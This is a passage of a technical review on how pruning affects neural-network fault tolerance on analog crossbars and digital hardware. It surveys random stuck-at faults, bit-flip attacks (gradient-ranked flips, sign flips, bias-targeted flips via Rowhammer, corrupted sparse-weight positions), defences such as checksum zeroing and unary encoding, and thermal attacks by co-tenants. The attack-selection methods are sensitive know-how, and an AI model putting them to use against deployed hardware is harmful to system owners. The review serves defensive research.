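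Random stuck-off faults hit about the same share of surviving weights as of all cells, so counting faults per surviving weight doesn't explain the different findings. Both studies had their best average results at moderate sparsity, although in Dangarikar and Merkel's experiment this could be due to chance. Moderate pruning may help because retraining has already compensated for the loss of small weights, which stuck-off faults could otherwise have removed with no retraining afterward.

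All the pruned networks in Dangarikar and Merkel's experiment had undergone adversarial training, which adds deliberately altered images to the training data to make a network harder to fool. In a separate comparison of unpruned networks, those with adversarial training lost accuracy at lower fault rates than those without it, and the gap became clear once more than 20% of the weights were faulty. Dangarikar and Merkel suggest that adversarial training moves the boundaries between classes away from the training images, and that faults push them back. They note that their results fit this explanation but don't confirm it. They didn't test pruning on networks with ordinary training, where its effect might be different.

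*PRUNIX* compares kinds of pruning under the same simulated faults. Its method removes both whole filters and individual weights, in amounts adjusted for each layer. The simulation set a growing share of ResNet-18's weights to zero, and each weight was equally likely to be zeroed whether or not it had been pruned. The mixed method preserved accuracy much better than removing only filters, and slightly worse than removing only individual weights. This suggests that structured pruning makes a network more fragile than unstructured pruning does, but it doesn't show whether either is better than no pruning.

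### Stuck-on faults and conflicting fault rates

These tests of pruning left out stuck-on faults. This omission matters more if such faults are common, and the studies contradict each other on how common they are. Huai and colleagues set 9.04% of cells to stuck-off and 1.75% to stuck-on, which makes stuck-off faults about 5.2 times as common. Yuan and colleagues assume the reverse, with stuck-on faults 5.2 times as common as stuck-off faults.

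Both papers cite the same earlier study of defects in resistive memory. Huai and colleagues use "stuck-at-one" to mean high resistance, while Yuan and colleagues use it to mean high conductance, which probably explains why the papers disagree.

How much pruning helps depends heavily on whether most faults are stuck-off or stuck-on. If 10.79% of cells are faulty, pruned cells stay in the crossbar and sparsity is 80%, Yuan and colleagues' formula gives 3.56% wrong weights when most faults are stuck-off, about two-thirds fewer than without pruning. When most are stuck-on, it gives 9.39%, only 13% fewer. Stuck-on faults may also do more damage, because they create large weights where the weights should be zero.

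When Yuan and colleagues tested pruned networks with both types of fault, they used only their special differential pairs, which represent zero with two fully on cells. An unpruned ResNet-18 with ordinary pairs lost 1.2 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a fault rate of 0.1%, while the pruned network with the special pairs lost 0.2 points. The pruned network stayed accurate at a fault rate of 1%, while the unpruned one failed badly at 0.5%. Because the networks differed in both pruning and the type of pair, these figures don't show how much of the improvement came from pruning.

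How a crossbar represents negative weights can affect fault tolerance even without pruning. In the same study, an unpruned network with offset subtraction was much less tolerant of faults than one with ordinary differential pairs.

### Pruning around known defects

Designers can also locate a chip's defects first and prune the weights that fall on them. A differential pair represents zero when its two cells have the same conductance, so if one cell is stuck, designers can program the other to match. If both cells are stuck, the pair represents zero unless one is stuck on and the other is stuck off.

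In *On Improving Fault Tolerance of Memristor Crossbar Based Neural Network Designs*, Jin, Pei and Wang use this property to repair networks. Their method first arranges the weights so that the faults change them as little as possible. It then sets any weights that are still far from their intended values to zero and retrains the network. A four-layer digit classifier lost almost no accuracy when 10% of its cells were faulty and at most 3% when 20% were. The method chooses which weights to prune based on the defects, so it may remove weights that magnitude pruning would have kept.

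In *Ternary Neural Network with Sparse Weight Optimization for Energy-Efficient Memristor Crossbar Deployment*, Van Nguyen (2026) prunes the working cells instead. Each weight is −1, 0 or 1. The method measures which weights are stuck and at what value, then keeps these values fixed during training. It sets the least important of the other weights to zero and retrains the rest. Van Nguyen tested this in circuit simulations with a model fitted to measurements of a real memory cell.

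For MNIST with 20% defects, accuracy was 73.7% when training ignored the defects and about 95% when it took them into account. This higher accuracy stayed about the same at sparsities from 0% to 80%. At 90% sparsity, accuracy fell to about 65% with 10% defects. It also fell sharply without defects, which suggests that the network had too few weights left.

On CIFAR-10, the method raised accuracy with 20% defects from 60.4% to about 90%. But only the network's fully connected layers ran on the simulated crossbars, so the result provides little evidence about faults in the convolutional layers, which contribute most to recognizing the image.

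Both methods require a defect map and retraining for each chip. Yuan and colleagues consider this impractical for mass-produced devices and point out that new defects can appear during use. Their method finds a level of pruning that suits many chips. It gradually raises the sparsity of all layers and tests each version with simulated faults. When accuracy drops too far, it stops pruning the smallest layers and continues with the larger ones.

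Structured pruning can also make room for backup copies. *Zero-Space Cost Fault Tolerance for Transformer-based Language Models on ReRAM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) applies this to the language model BERT. In each layer, over 99% of the weights are smaller than half of the largest one, so their leading bit is zero. A stuck-on fault in that bit would turn a small weight into one of the largest in the layer.

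Li and colleagues store the leading bits inverted, so most of the cells holding them are fully on and stuck-on faults leave them correct. They also keep three copies of the leading bits and use the median of the three results, which removes the effect of one badly wrong copy. In an 8-bit model, the extra copies fit into the freed space if pruning removes more than 30% of the columns. Without faults, pruning BERT this much lowered its scores on nine language tasks by less than 1%. But the copies occupy crossbar space that the designer could otherwise remove to save energy.

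### Faults in compressed digital networks

Like Vinck and colleagues' radiation simulations, other studies of digital networks suggest that pruning makes faults less frequent but each one more harmful. In *Balancing Robustness and Efficiency in Embedded DNNs Through Activation Function Selection*, Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe (2025) simulated single bit flips in three networks that classify every pixel of a road scene. Each network had 31.14 million weights before pruning, which removed whole filters. Each used a different activation function, which converts a neuron's sum into its output. The last two columns give the average share of pixels whose class changed after one bit flip.

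| Activation function | Weights after pruning | Before pruning | After pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.32 million | 4.21% | 6.16% |
| Sigmoid | 1.38 million | 2.55% | 2.87% |
| Hard sigmoid | 1.47 million | 2.30% | 3.36% |

Each bit flip did 13% to 46% more damage after pruning, but radiation would hit the smaller memory less often. If every stored bit is equally likely to flip, the pruned ReLU network would have about 97 times fewer flips and, by this rough calculation, about 66 times less total expected damage. *Designing DNNs for a trade-off between robustness and processing performance* (2024) also reports more damage per flip after pruning in networks with the same three activation functions, with the smallest increase in the sigmoid network. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues had cut their sigmoid network's arithmetic the least, although it kept slightly fewer weights than the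 hard sigmoid network.

Much of the damage came from storing the weights as 32-bit floating-point numbers, because flipping the leading bit of the exponent can make a weight enormous. When Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues converted the pruned networks to 8-bit integer weights, the average damage per flip fell to between 0.14% and 0.76%, well below that of the original unpruned networks. A crossbar cell can't store such enormous values either, so the increases in the table may not apply to analog hardware.

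*From Arithmetic to Logic* calculates an estimate of the expected error in a network's output when each stored bit can flip independently. Higher sparsity reduces this error, as do lower precision, limited neuron outputs and fewer successive layers. This is compatible with each flip doing more damage in the pruned pixel classifiers, because the calculation covers all the flips a network is likely to suffer.

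### How far the experiments explain the disagreement

The table compares the main studies that tested networks with and without pruning.

| Study | What the researchers simulated | Errors | Effect of pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhattacharjee and colleagues | Crossbars, with pruned parts removed | Wire resistance and device variation | Larger losses, except for VGG16 on 64×64 crossbars |
| Huai and colleagues | Crossbars, with pruned parts removed | Programming errors and stuck cells | Larger losses for LeNet-5 |
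| Yuan and colleagues | Crossbars, with pruned cells kept | Stuck-off faults | Smallest loss at 60% sparsity on CIFAR-10 |
| Dangarikar and Merkel | Ordinary software | Surviving weights set to zero | No significant effect |
| Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues | Digital networks, with filters removed | Single bit flips | More damage per flip, but fewer bits to flip |

The amount of pruning probably explains much of the disagreement. The largest losses in the first two rows come from networks with about 95% of their weights pruned. Yuan and colleagues also found that heavy pruning started to undo the benefit. Column-length pruning left VGG11 with about 20% of its weights, and its loss was only three points larger than the unpruned network's.

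The type of error also matters. Pruning and retraining prepare a network for stuck-off faults, which remove weights, but not for wire resistance and programming errors, which distort the remaining weights. In both crossbar studies that found larger losses, the pruned parts were also removed from the hardware, leaving no low-conductance cells in their place to reduce the currents. Because the studies differ in both error type and pruning method, they can't show which matters more.

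Faults also matter more in some layers than in others. Chowdhury and colleagues simulated an unpruned digit classifier in magnetic memory and corrupted one 32×32 block at a time. When up to 90% of a block's bits were wrong, accuracy fell from 69% to about 61% for blocks in the first layer, but to as little as 17% for blocks in the last. The comparison exaggerates the difference between layers, because one block makes up about 2% of the first layer and a third of the last. It still suggests that two networks with the same overall sparsity can differ in fault tolerance if pruning removed more weights from the small layers of one than of the other.

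Harder tasks may leave less room for pruning. On ImageNet, Yuan and colleagues saw the clearest benefit at only 30% sparsity, where pruning reduced the accuracy loss by up to 2 percentage points at a stuck-off fault rate of 2.4%. Results from MNIST may therefore make pruning look safer than it is for harder tasks, since even a heavily pruned network can have weights to spare on MNIST.

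## Simulations of attacks that choose which weights to change

Random faults seldom hit the bits that matter most, but an attacker with a copy of the network can calculate which bits those are. The first simulation of such an attack, in 2019, used an unpruned ResNet-18 on ordinary digital hardware. Flipping 13 of the network's 93 million bits cut its accuracy on ImageNet from 69.8% to 0.1%, while flipping 100 bits at random lowered it by less than 1%.

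On an analog accelerator, the same attack targets the digital memory that feeds the analog part. If a crossbar holds its weights permanently, the attacker has to corrupt the digital copy before the hardware programs the cells, or attack the cells by other means, such as heat.

### How the attack finds its targets

The attacker runs the network on a small batch of images and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every weight. Multiplying a weight's gradient by the change that a bit flip would cause in that weight estimates how much the flip would increase the loss. This product is the first term of the loss formula used earlier for single faults. The attacker makes the flip with the largest estimated increase, then recomputes the gradients and repeats.

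In the usual format for 8-bit integers, the leading bit is worth −128 and the rest are worth 64, 32 and so on down to 1. Flipping the leading bit therefore has 128 times the estimated effect of flipping the last one. In *RADAR*, Li, Rakin and colleagues (2021) simulated 100 ten-flip attacks on each of two unpruned image classifiers. All 1,000 flips in ResNet-20 hit a leading bit, as did 913 of the 1,000 in ResNet-18. An attacker restricted to the second bit needed about 30 flips to do as much damage to ResNet-20 as ten flips of leading bits.

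Most of the weights the attack chose were small, between −32 and 32. Li, Rakin and colleagues attribute the damage to the jump from a small value to a very large one. But flipping the leading bit changes any weight by 128 steps, whatever its size, so the attack may choose small weights mainly because most weights are small.

The 2019 attack requires the weights, some data, the ability to run the network and precise control over which bits flip. *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv, 2025) describes a newer attack that requires no data and does not involve running the network. It reverses the signs of the largest weights in the early layers. Two sign flips cut the accuracy of ResNet-50 on ImageNet by 99.8%, and two flips reduced a large language model's accuracy from 78% to 0%. In ShuffleNetV2, another image classifier, one flip in the first two layers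 cut accuracy by 93.9%, compared with 0.01% for one flip in the last ten layers.

This attack targets large weights because of the number format. A 32-bit floating-point number has a separate sign bit, and flipping it turns a weight *w* into −*w*, a change of 2|*w*|, so the largest weights change the most. Magnitude pruning keeps these weights, so it doesn't remove the attack's targets.

*Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that also doesn't require knowing the weights. Networks with 8-bit weights usually keep a few small sets of numbers at higher precision, such as the biases, which the hardware adds to each neuron's sum. In six image and speech networks, the squared change in the output from a random flip was 65 to 12,000 times as large for a typical set of biases as for a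 typical set of weights. The attack targets these higher-precision sets and can use a flip in any of their bits. If the flips land where intended, it reduces each of ten networks to guessing in at least 81.5% of runs, with a median of at most 24 flips.

The attack is much more practical when it can use any bit, because attackers can flip only a few cells in a memory chip. On simulated memory where one bit in 100 million is vulnerable, it succeeded in up to 84% of runs, while three earlier attacks always failed. Abumandour and colleagues also used Rowhammer to carry it out on a real computer with an Intel processor. The accuracy of four language models fell to chance level in the median attack, and ResNet-50's fell from 96% to 21%.

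None of those networks was pruned, and none ran on analog hardware. Pruning usually leaves biases alone, except when structured pruning removes a channel along with its bias. An analog accelerator that adds its biases in digital logic, after the ADCs, could have the same weak point no matter how sparse its weights are. The attacker would still need to know the network's architecture and run a program on the same computer.

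### Stored zeros and stored positions

A pruned network takes up as much memory as it did before pruning if the memory still holds a full table of 8-bit weights, with each pruned weight stored as eight zeros. Flipping the leading bit of a pruned weight changes it from 0 to −128, the largest magnitude the format allows, so a weight that should contribute nothing becomes one of the strongest in its column. Unstructured pruning with this kind of storage leaves the attacker as many bits to choose from as before.

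Pruning changes what a bit flip can do to a weight. The weight −3 is 11111101 in binary, and flipping its leading bit gives 125. If pruning has set the weight to zero, the same flip gives −128. The attacks on ResNet-18 strongly favoured large positive values. Of their 1,000 flips, 897 turned a negative weight positive and only 16 flipped a leading bit the other way. This is probably because many neurons output zero when their sum is negative, so a large negative weight can reduce a neuron's output to zero, but a large positive one can make it very high. A stored zero may therefore be a poor target in some networks. In ResNet-20, however, a third of the flips produced negative values. An attacker could also turn a zero into 64 by flipping the second bit.

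The sign attack has no effect on pruned weights stored in floating-point format, because reversing the sign of zero leaves it at zero. Flipping the leading bit of the exponent, however, changes a 32-bit zero to 2, which is far larger than typical weights.

In a compressed format, an attacker can't corrupt the zeros but can change the list of positions. Suppose a weight of 0.9 belongs in row 5, or 0101 in binary. Flipping the leading bit of the position moves the weight to row 13, or 1101. The value is still 0.9, but the network loses a correct connection and gains an incorrect one. In formats that store each position as the distance from the previous surviving weight, one flip would also shift all the later weights in the list.

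In *SparseBFA*, Lee and Chandrakasan simulated an attack on the stored positions of the surviving weights in pruned digital networks. The attack tries flipping bits in these positions, keeps the flip that raises the loss the most, and repeats. An exhaustive search runs the network once for every position bit. A layer with 64 input channels and 64 filters of 3 by 3 weights has 36,864 weights. At 95% sparsity about 1,840 survive, and if each position takes 16 bits, an exhaustive search needs about 29,500 runs to find a single flip. Lee and Chandrakasan shorten the search by testing only the weights that seem most important by measures borrowed from pruning.

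The table shows the average number of flips needed to reduce the accuracy of five image classifiers to roughly that of guessing (below 11% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes).

| Network and images | Sparsity | Accuracy before attack | Flips, all layers | Flips, without first and last layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-layer network, CIFAR-10 | 98.66% | 86.83% | 1.4 | 3.0 |
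| Wide residual network, CIFAR-10 | 94.37% | 93.14% | 1.0 | 12.8 |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | 94.37% | 90.06% | 6.8 | 8.8 |
| ResNet-50, TinyImageNet | 94.37% | 60.18% | 3.2 | 11.8 |
| MobileNetV2, TinyImageNet | 92.50% | 43.88% | 1.4 | 2.8 |

A single flip in the first layer was often enough, but an object detector with 82.2% sparsity needed 34.2 flips on average. Random flips in the positions did little damage.

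Lee and Chandrakasan also found that sparser networks were more vulnerable, which they attribute to attackers having more flips to choose from. This is puzzling, because a sparser network has fewer remaining weights whose positions an attacker could change. Sparser networks may instead be more vulnerable because each remaining weight matters more.

Position flips matter for an analog accelerator only if it loads its weights from a compressed file or uses a table to direct inputs to the right rows. A designer could protect the first and last layers by storing them uncompressed. This would take little extra memory in most networks, but it would expose those layers' values to the ordinary attack.

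### Is a pruned network easier to attack than a dense one?

The SparseBFA results don't answer this, because an unpruned network has no stored positions to corrupt. A direct test would attack a dense network and a pruned copy with the same number of bit flips, letting the attacker target either the values or the positions stored for the copy. The closest studies compare dense and pruned networks under random flips.

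Their results conflict, as they do for other random faults. *Reliability Evaluation of Compressed Deep Learning Models* (2020) simulated single bit flips in three image networks at several sparsities, and found conditions in which pruning made the system nine times as resilient. *Designing DNNs for a trade-off between robustness and processing performance* found that error rates rose after pruning. In *Reliability Analysis of Compressed CNNs*, Ribes combined pruning with two other kinds of compression that reduced memory use by up to 86.3 times. Single random faults then lowered accuracy by up to 13.56%, but the effect of pruning can't be separated from that of the other two methods.

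Dangarikar and Merkel found no significant effect of pruning in tests of random faults, but they explicitly leave deliberate attacks out of their study. Random tests can't replace tests of deliberate attacks, because pruning can raise the average harm of a flip without changing the worst few flips, which an attacker would choose. The worst flips could also become more harmful even when random tests show little average harm, if retraining makes the surviving weights more sensitive or compression adds positions to corrupt.

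### Setting suspect weights to zero

This research also uses pruning to repair corrupted weights. *RADAR* proposes a defence that checks the weights each time the processor loads them from memory and sets any suspicious group to zero. Most weights are close to zero, so zero is a better guess at the original value than a corrupted value near 127 or −128.

To find the suspicious groups, the defence adds up the weights in each group and keeps two bits of the sum in protected memory. One bit changes whenever the sum moves by 128, as it does when a single leading bit flips. The other catches two flips in the same direction, which move the sum by 256. Two flips in opposite directions cancel out and leave both bits unchanged. To stop an attacker from exploiting this, the defence uses a secret key to choose which weights to subtract instead of add, and forms each group from weights in different parts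 of the layer.

In simulations of unpruned 8-bit networks, flipping ten bits reduced ResNet-18's accuracy on ImageNet from 69.79% to 0.18%. Setting the weights in suspicious groups to zero restored accuracy to 66.33% with groups of 128 weights and 60.69% with groups of 512. With groups of eight, ResNet-20's accuracy rose from 18.01% to 81.07%, compared with 90.15% before the attack. For ResNet-18, groups of 512 needed 5.6 kilobytes of protected memory, and checking them added less than 2% to the running time.

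Accuracy stayed nine points below its original level, a large loss given that ten groups of 512 contain only 5,120 weights, or about 0.04% of the network. Ordinary magnitude pruning can remove a thousand times as many weights with less harm, because it picks the least important ones and retrains the rest. Undetected flips probably also contributed to the loss, since the check missed about one flip in every two attacks.

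Li, Rakin and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the check but not the secret key. This attacker adds ten flips in the opposite direction to try to cancel the changes in the sums. Detection became much worse when the groups consisted of neighbouring weights, but stayed about the same when they mixed weights from across the layer. The two-bit check is less effective against flips outside the leading bit, but adding a third bit to the check can cover the next position.

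The check protects weight values. On a pruned network stored in a compressed format, it wouldn't detect a flipped bit in a stored position unless the designer included the positions in the sums. It also doesn't cover a crossbar after programming unless the hardware can read the conductances back precisely enough to repeat the check.

### A defence for photonic accelerators

Lu and colleagues simulate both the attack and the repair on an analog photonic accelerator whose weights have 4 to 8 bits. The attacker knows the network and all its weights, has a small batch of images and can run the chip to obtain gradients. The attacker can flip up to 100 bits but can't alter the scaling factors, address mappings or look-up tables. This restriction may rule out attacks on the recorded positions of the remaining weights in a compressed pruned network.

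A second limit applies to the attacker's computation, and it affects how well they choose which bits to flip. Ranking the bits again after each flip takes as much computation as three runs of the network. An attacker who reaches the limit uses the latest ranking to flip the leading bits of the most sensitive remaining weights. For an 8-bit version of VGG-8, an image classifier with six layers of weights, the attack lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 88% to 53.6% with a limit of 20 runs, and to 13.5% with a limit of 900. Sixteen images were enough to rank the bits well.

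The first part of the defence stores the most vulnerable weights in memory as unary numbers. Unary encoding represents a number by a count of ones, so 4 becomes 1111 followed by zeros. Each bit is worth one step, so flipping any bit changes the weight by 1, whereas flipping the most significant bit of an ordinary 8-bit weight changes it by 128. The photonic hardware can use the unary number directly because its light modulators consist of equal segments, each controlled by one bit.

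An 8-bit weight takes 255 bits in unary, so Lu and colleagues protect very few weights. They score each weight with the two-term loss formula, using the change that flipping its leading bit would cause, and then simulate attacks to decide which selection works best. The placement of the protection matters more than the amount. Protecting 0.1% of the weights gave a mean accuracy of 80.1% under attack when all of them were in the most sensitive layers, and 39.2% when they were spread evenly over the layers. Most of the vulnerable weights are also small, so the memory can leave out the long run of identical bits at one end of each number. With 0.2% of the weights protected, this cut the extra memory from 6.7% to 1.07%.

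The second part works after an attack. It uses the same group sums as *RADAR* to find suspicious weights, but "locks" them to values chosen in advance instead of setting them to zero. If a group contains the weights 5, 6 and 7, locking them all to 6 leaves errors of at most 1, while zeroing leaves errors of 5 to 7. The group size and the number of possible locked values are chosen by a search for each layer. In one solution for VGG-8, each weight in the first layer is its own group, with eight possible locked values, which amounts to a 3-bit backup of every weight. The fifth layer has groups of 128 weights.

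The table compares mean accuracy over a range of computing budgets and five sets of attack images. The last column gives the extra memory for the combined defence. Zeroing needed 3.13% to 4.17% extra memory.

| Network and weight precision | No attack | Attack, no defence | Zeroing | Unary encoding and locking | Extra memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-8, 4 bits | 87.7% | 75.9% | 70.7% | 84.7% | 0.84% |
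| VGG-8, 6 bits | 88.0% | 61.7% | 66.1% | 86.5% | 2.04% |
| VGG-8, 8 bits | 88.0% | 32.9% | 48.6% | 86.7% | 2.36% |
| ResNet-18, 4 bits | 61.3% | 54.8% | 47.7% | 57.4% | 2.17% |
| ResNet-18, 6 bits | 60.6% | 22.9% | 44.8% | 58.9% | 2.26% |
| ResNet-18, 8 bits | 60.2% | 9.9% | 39.7% | 58.1% | 3.03% |

The ResNet-18 figures are for CIFAR-100, a harder task than CIFAR-10. Zeroing helped at 6 and 8 bits but made things worse at 4 bits, because it also zeroes the other weights in the group. With groups of 16, each detected flip can zero 15 correct weights, so 100 flips can zero up to 1,500. Lu and colleagues describe this as the network attacking itself. Zeroing the attacked weight isn't the cause, because that moves it no further from its correct value than the flip did. A leading-bit flip moves a 4-bit weight by eight steps, and no 4-bit weight is more than eight steps from zero.

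The same thing happens at 8 bits, but there the attack is so damaging that zeroing still helps on balance. The groups were also smaller, with eight weights each, so zeroing a group destroyed at most seven correct weights. At 4 bits the attack lowered VGG-8's accuracy by only 12 points, so there was little to repair. Zeroing probably did so much better in *RADAR* partly because the attacker made ten flips instead of 100.

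Lu and colleagues study pruning as a defence and don't test whether a network pruned for energy is easier to attack, which leaves a large gap on the question of whether pruning weakens security. Such a network might respond quite differently to zeroing. At 80% sparsity, four-fifths of the weights in an average group should already be zero, so zeroing the group would restore those weights exactly. It would also erase the few surviving weights, which would probably be harder to spare. A designer could avoid losing them by keeping a protected record of which weights are pruned and resetting only those, which would take one bit of storage per weight.

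The paper's title credits "nonideality" with defending the network, but this mostly refers to low precision and sparsity. Random noise in the analog circuit gave no clear protection. When Lu and colleagues raised the noise to six times its usual level, accuracy after the attack with the most resources rose only from 13.5% to 18.1%, and the noise itself did considerable harm when the attacker had little time. They tested only the standard attack, and an attacker who knew about the defence might avoid leading bits or unary weights.

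Low precision does help, as the undefended results in the table show. He, Rakin and colleagues (2020) trained networks with 1-bit weights in *Defending and Harnessing the Bit-Flip Based Adversarial Weight Attack*. The attacker then needed 19.3 times as many flips for ResNet-20 and 480.1 times as many for VGG-11. When Lu and colleagues tried this training on VGG-8, mean accuracy under attack was 80.4%. However, 1-bit weights are hard to combine with unstructured pruning, because each weight is either −1 or 1 and cannot be zero. Structured pruning could still remove whole channels.

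### Attacks that exploit variation between cells

An attacker may be able to exploit the small conductance errors in a resistive crossbar's cells, which a well-trained network normally tolerates. Lv, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Variation Enhanced Attacks Against RRAM-based Neuromorphic Computing System*, simulated an attacker who measures these errors and makes changes that add to them. They tested a small digit classifier and a wide residual network for CIFAR-10. Both networks were unpruned and had 8-bit weights.

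One of their two attacks changes weights so that the network gives a chosen wrong answer for one particular image but still works on others. It computes gradients for the network on the chip, including its deviations, and changes the weights with the largest gradients in each target layer. When it targeted the last two layers, it had to change 40 weights in the digit classifier and 20 in the CIFAR-10 network, which reduced overall accuracy by 0.5% and 0.9%, respectively. An earlier gradient method needed 1,170 and 198 changes and reduced accuracy more. Another method changes only one bias, but it reduced the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by 24.4%, which an owner would soon notice.

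The new attack depends on the deviations, since it failed on an exact copy of the network without them. The attack is hard to carry out because the deviations differ from chip to chip, so the attacker has to test the victim's own crossbar before changing its weights. Drift could also gradually make the measurements out of date. Lv and colleagues use the number of changed weights to measure the attacker's effort, but they don't simulate how the attacker would physically change them.

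Their other attack leaves the weights alone and alters up to ten pixels of an image that an ordinary attack has already modified. It picks the pixels where the gradients of the exact network and the network on the simulated crossbar differ most. Nearly all such images fooled the crossbar network, even though both networks had been trained to resist altered images. On images modified only by the ordinary attack, the CIFAR-10 network was 30.9% accurate on the crossbar and 49.7% accurate in exact arithmetic. But the crossbar version was also more accurate on unmodified images, at 91.1% against 85.1%, so differences in training may explain part of the gap.

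Pruning could strengthen or weaken these attacks. Structured pruning removes cells along with their deviations, leaving the attacker fewer errors to build on. Unstructured pruning keeps the cells, whose small leftover currents can still deviate, and leaves the network fewer weights to absorb the errors. To counter changes to the weights, Lv and colleagues suggest regularly running known test images. If the network's confidence shifts, the device compares its cells with a backup copy and reprograms those that differ. The backup could be small for a pruned network, but the device would also have to check the pruned cells, since an attacker can change those too.

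## Experiments and simulations with heat and lasers

Heat, laser light and repeated writing can change an analog cell's conductance while the digital copy of the weights stays correct. Researchers have measured several of these effects on resistive cells in the laboratory. The attacks on whole crossbars and networks were simulated, none of them on a pruned network. The measurements are still relevant to pruning because they show how cells behave in the off state, which differential pairs use to store pruned weights.

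### Overheating a neighbour's crossbars

A crossbar's power rises with its conductances and with the square of its row voltages, so a tenant of a shared chip can use its own crossbars as heaters. In *PHANTOM*, Bommana and colleagues simulate this attack on a resistive-memory chip divided into tiles of 96 crossbars, with separate tiles for each tenant. The table shows the attack's four versions.

| Version | Attacker's inputs | Attacker's weights | Provider checks |
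|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | Maximum in the first layer only | An ordinary network | Weights |
| A1 | As high as possible in every layer | Custom, but with a normal-looking distribution | Weights |
| A2 | Ordinary images | All at the maximum | Inputs |
| A3 | Maximum | All at the maximum | Neither |

A0 produced no measurable heating. A1 overcomes this with a custom activation function that adds a constant to each layer's output, so that later layers also receive high inputs.

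The simulation first estimates how much power each tile uses while the networks run. HotSpot, a thermal simulator, combines these estimates with the chip's layout to calculate each tile's temperature, assuming an ambient temperature of 300 K (27 °C). PytorX, a crossbar simulator, then adjusts the conductances in each of the victim's tiles and measures accuracy on CIFAR-10.

The worst results for an ordinary flat chip came from A3 when the attacker held 80% of the tiles. DenseNet40 in the table is a 40-layer image classifier.

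| Victim's network | Attacker's tiles | Temperature rise | Accuracy before | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 164 | Over 30 K | 93.14% | 54.57% |
| DenseNet40 | 272 | Over 50 K | 86.92% | 17.76% |
| VGG8 | 56 | About 15 K | 85.90% | 81.61% |

Accuracy fell significantly only when the attacker held at least half of the tiles. The layout mattered too, because even the weaker A1 did serious damage when two rings of the attacker's tiles surrounded the victim. In a chip with two stacked layers, the victim was affected most when its layer was farther from the heat sink. There, ResNet18 lost about 3% of its accuracy from normal operation alone.

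VGG8 probably did well because the simulation sizes the chip by giving the attacker four tiles for each of the victim's, so a smaller victim faces a smaller attacker. Under this rule, pruning away some of the victim's tiles would appear to protect it. On a chip of fixed size, however, the attacker could take the freed tiles. ResNet18 occupied 41 of 205 tiles. If structured pruning cut this to 10 and the attacker took the rest, the attacker's share would rise from 80% to 95%.

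### What heat does to a pruned column

The simulated damage depends on how conductance changes with temperature. Bommana and colleagues assume that off-state conductance stays constant while on-state conductance falls linearly, from 20 times the off-state value at 300 K to 10 times at 400 K (127 °C). Smagulova, Fouda and Eltawil (2022), in *Thermal Heating in ReRAM Crossbar Arrays*, also say that a falling on/off ratio lowers accuracy.

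To check their assumption, Bommana and colleagues used measurements from a real chip with a 32 × 32 crossbar. The measurements covered 100 cells set to ten conductance levels, at varying temperatures. From 300 K to 400 K, the on-state conductance fell from 190 to 150 nanosiemens (nS), while the off-state conductance rose from 15 to 20 nS. The on/off ratio therefore fell by about 40%, fairly close to the 50% in the model. However, only the on state changes in the model, whereas the chip's off-state conductance also rose by a third.

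This difference matters for a pruned network, where most cells may be off. The table applies the measured values to a column with 32 surviving and 96 pruned cells. The calculation is illustrative, since Bommana and colleagues did not test pruned networks. It assumes that the surviving cells are fully on and that all rows have the same voltage, so the current is proportional to the total conductance.

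| Cells | 300 K | 400 K | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 surviving cells | 6,080 nS | 4,800 nS | −21% |
| 96 pruned cells | 1,440 nS | 1,920 nS | +33% |
| Whole column | 7,520 nS | 6,720 nS | −11% |
| Whole column if the off state stayed at 15 nS | 7,520 nS | 6,240 nS | −17% |
| Dense column of 128 fully on cells | 24,320 nS | 19,200 nS | −21% |

The pruned cells' extra current offsets part of the loss from the surviving cells, so the total falls by only 11%. This happens only when both groups of rows are active. If an input activates only the 96 pruned rows, the correct result is zero, but heating adds 480 nS, as much as two and a half surviving cells. A circuit that subtracts a fixed amount for the leftover current at room temperature would not remove this error. Structured pruning would avoid it by leaving no pruned cells in the column.

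Differential pairs remove most of the problem. Both cells of a pruned pair rise from 15 to 20 nS, so their difference stays zero. A surviving pair falls from 190 − 15 = 175 nS to 150 − 20 = 130 nS, a loss of 26%, and a dense column of such pairs loses the same percentage. Real cells won't all change equally, but if the rise in each off cell varied independently with a standard deviation of 2 nS, the 96 pruned pairs would add an error of about 28 nS, roughly a fifth of one surviving weight.

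With differential pairs, then, the surviving weights cause nearly all of the error. Whether pruning makes the attack worse depends on how well the network tolerates weaker signals. The simulations of wire resistance, which also weakens signals, suggest that heavily pruned networks may tolerate them poorly.

The same arithmetic suggests that *PHANTOM* overstates the damage for cells like those on the measured chip. For a 50 K temperature rise, its model reduces a surviving differential pair by about 26%, while interpolating between the chip's measured values gives a reduction of about 13%. Other resistive cells may behave more like the model, whose on/off ratio of 20 comes from measurements of a different material.

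### Keeping important weights away from the heat

Bommana and colleagues' defence sets the most important weights to zero in the crossbar and calculates their contribution digitally. If a weight is 150, for example, its cell stores the lowest conductance and a digital circuit adds 150 times the input to the ADC's result. The method chooses the top 10% of weights in each layer, ranked by the measure of importance that *Optimal Brain Damage* used for pruning.

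In most of the simulated attacks, this restored accuracy to within 1 or 2% of normal and used about 6% more energy. It worked up to a temperature rise of about 25 K, but failed for DenseNet40 when the attacker held 80% of the tiles. Bommana and colleagues therefore recommend temperature sensors that raise an alarm at a 25 K rise, since a lower threshold might flag honest tenants.

The defence in effect turns the network's most important cells into pruned cells, so it relies on the off state being stable. The chip measurements support this only partly. Between 300 K and 400 K, an off cell gained 5 nS, but a fully on cell lost 40 nS, so the defence would still make the error from such a cell eight times smaller.

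Unstructured pruning could let the defence cover more of the network. The digital circuit can replace about 10% of a tile's cells, which at 80% sparsity would be enough for about half of the surviving weights if they were spread evenly. Structured pruning leaves dense crossbars, so the same circuit would cover only about a tenth of their weights.

### Laser tests on real cells

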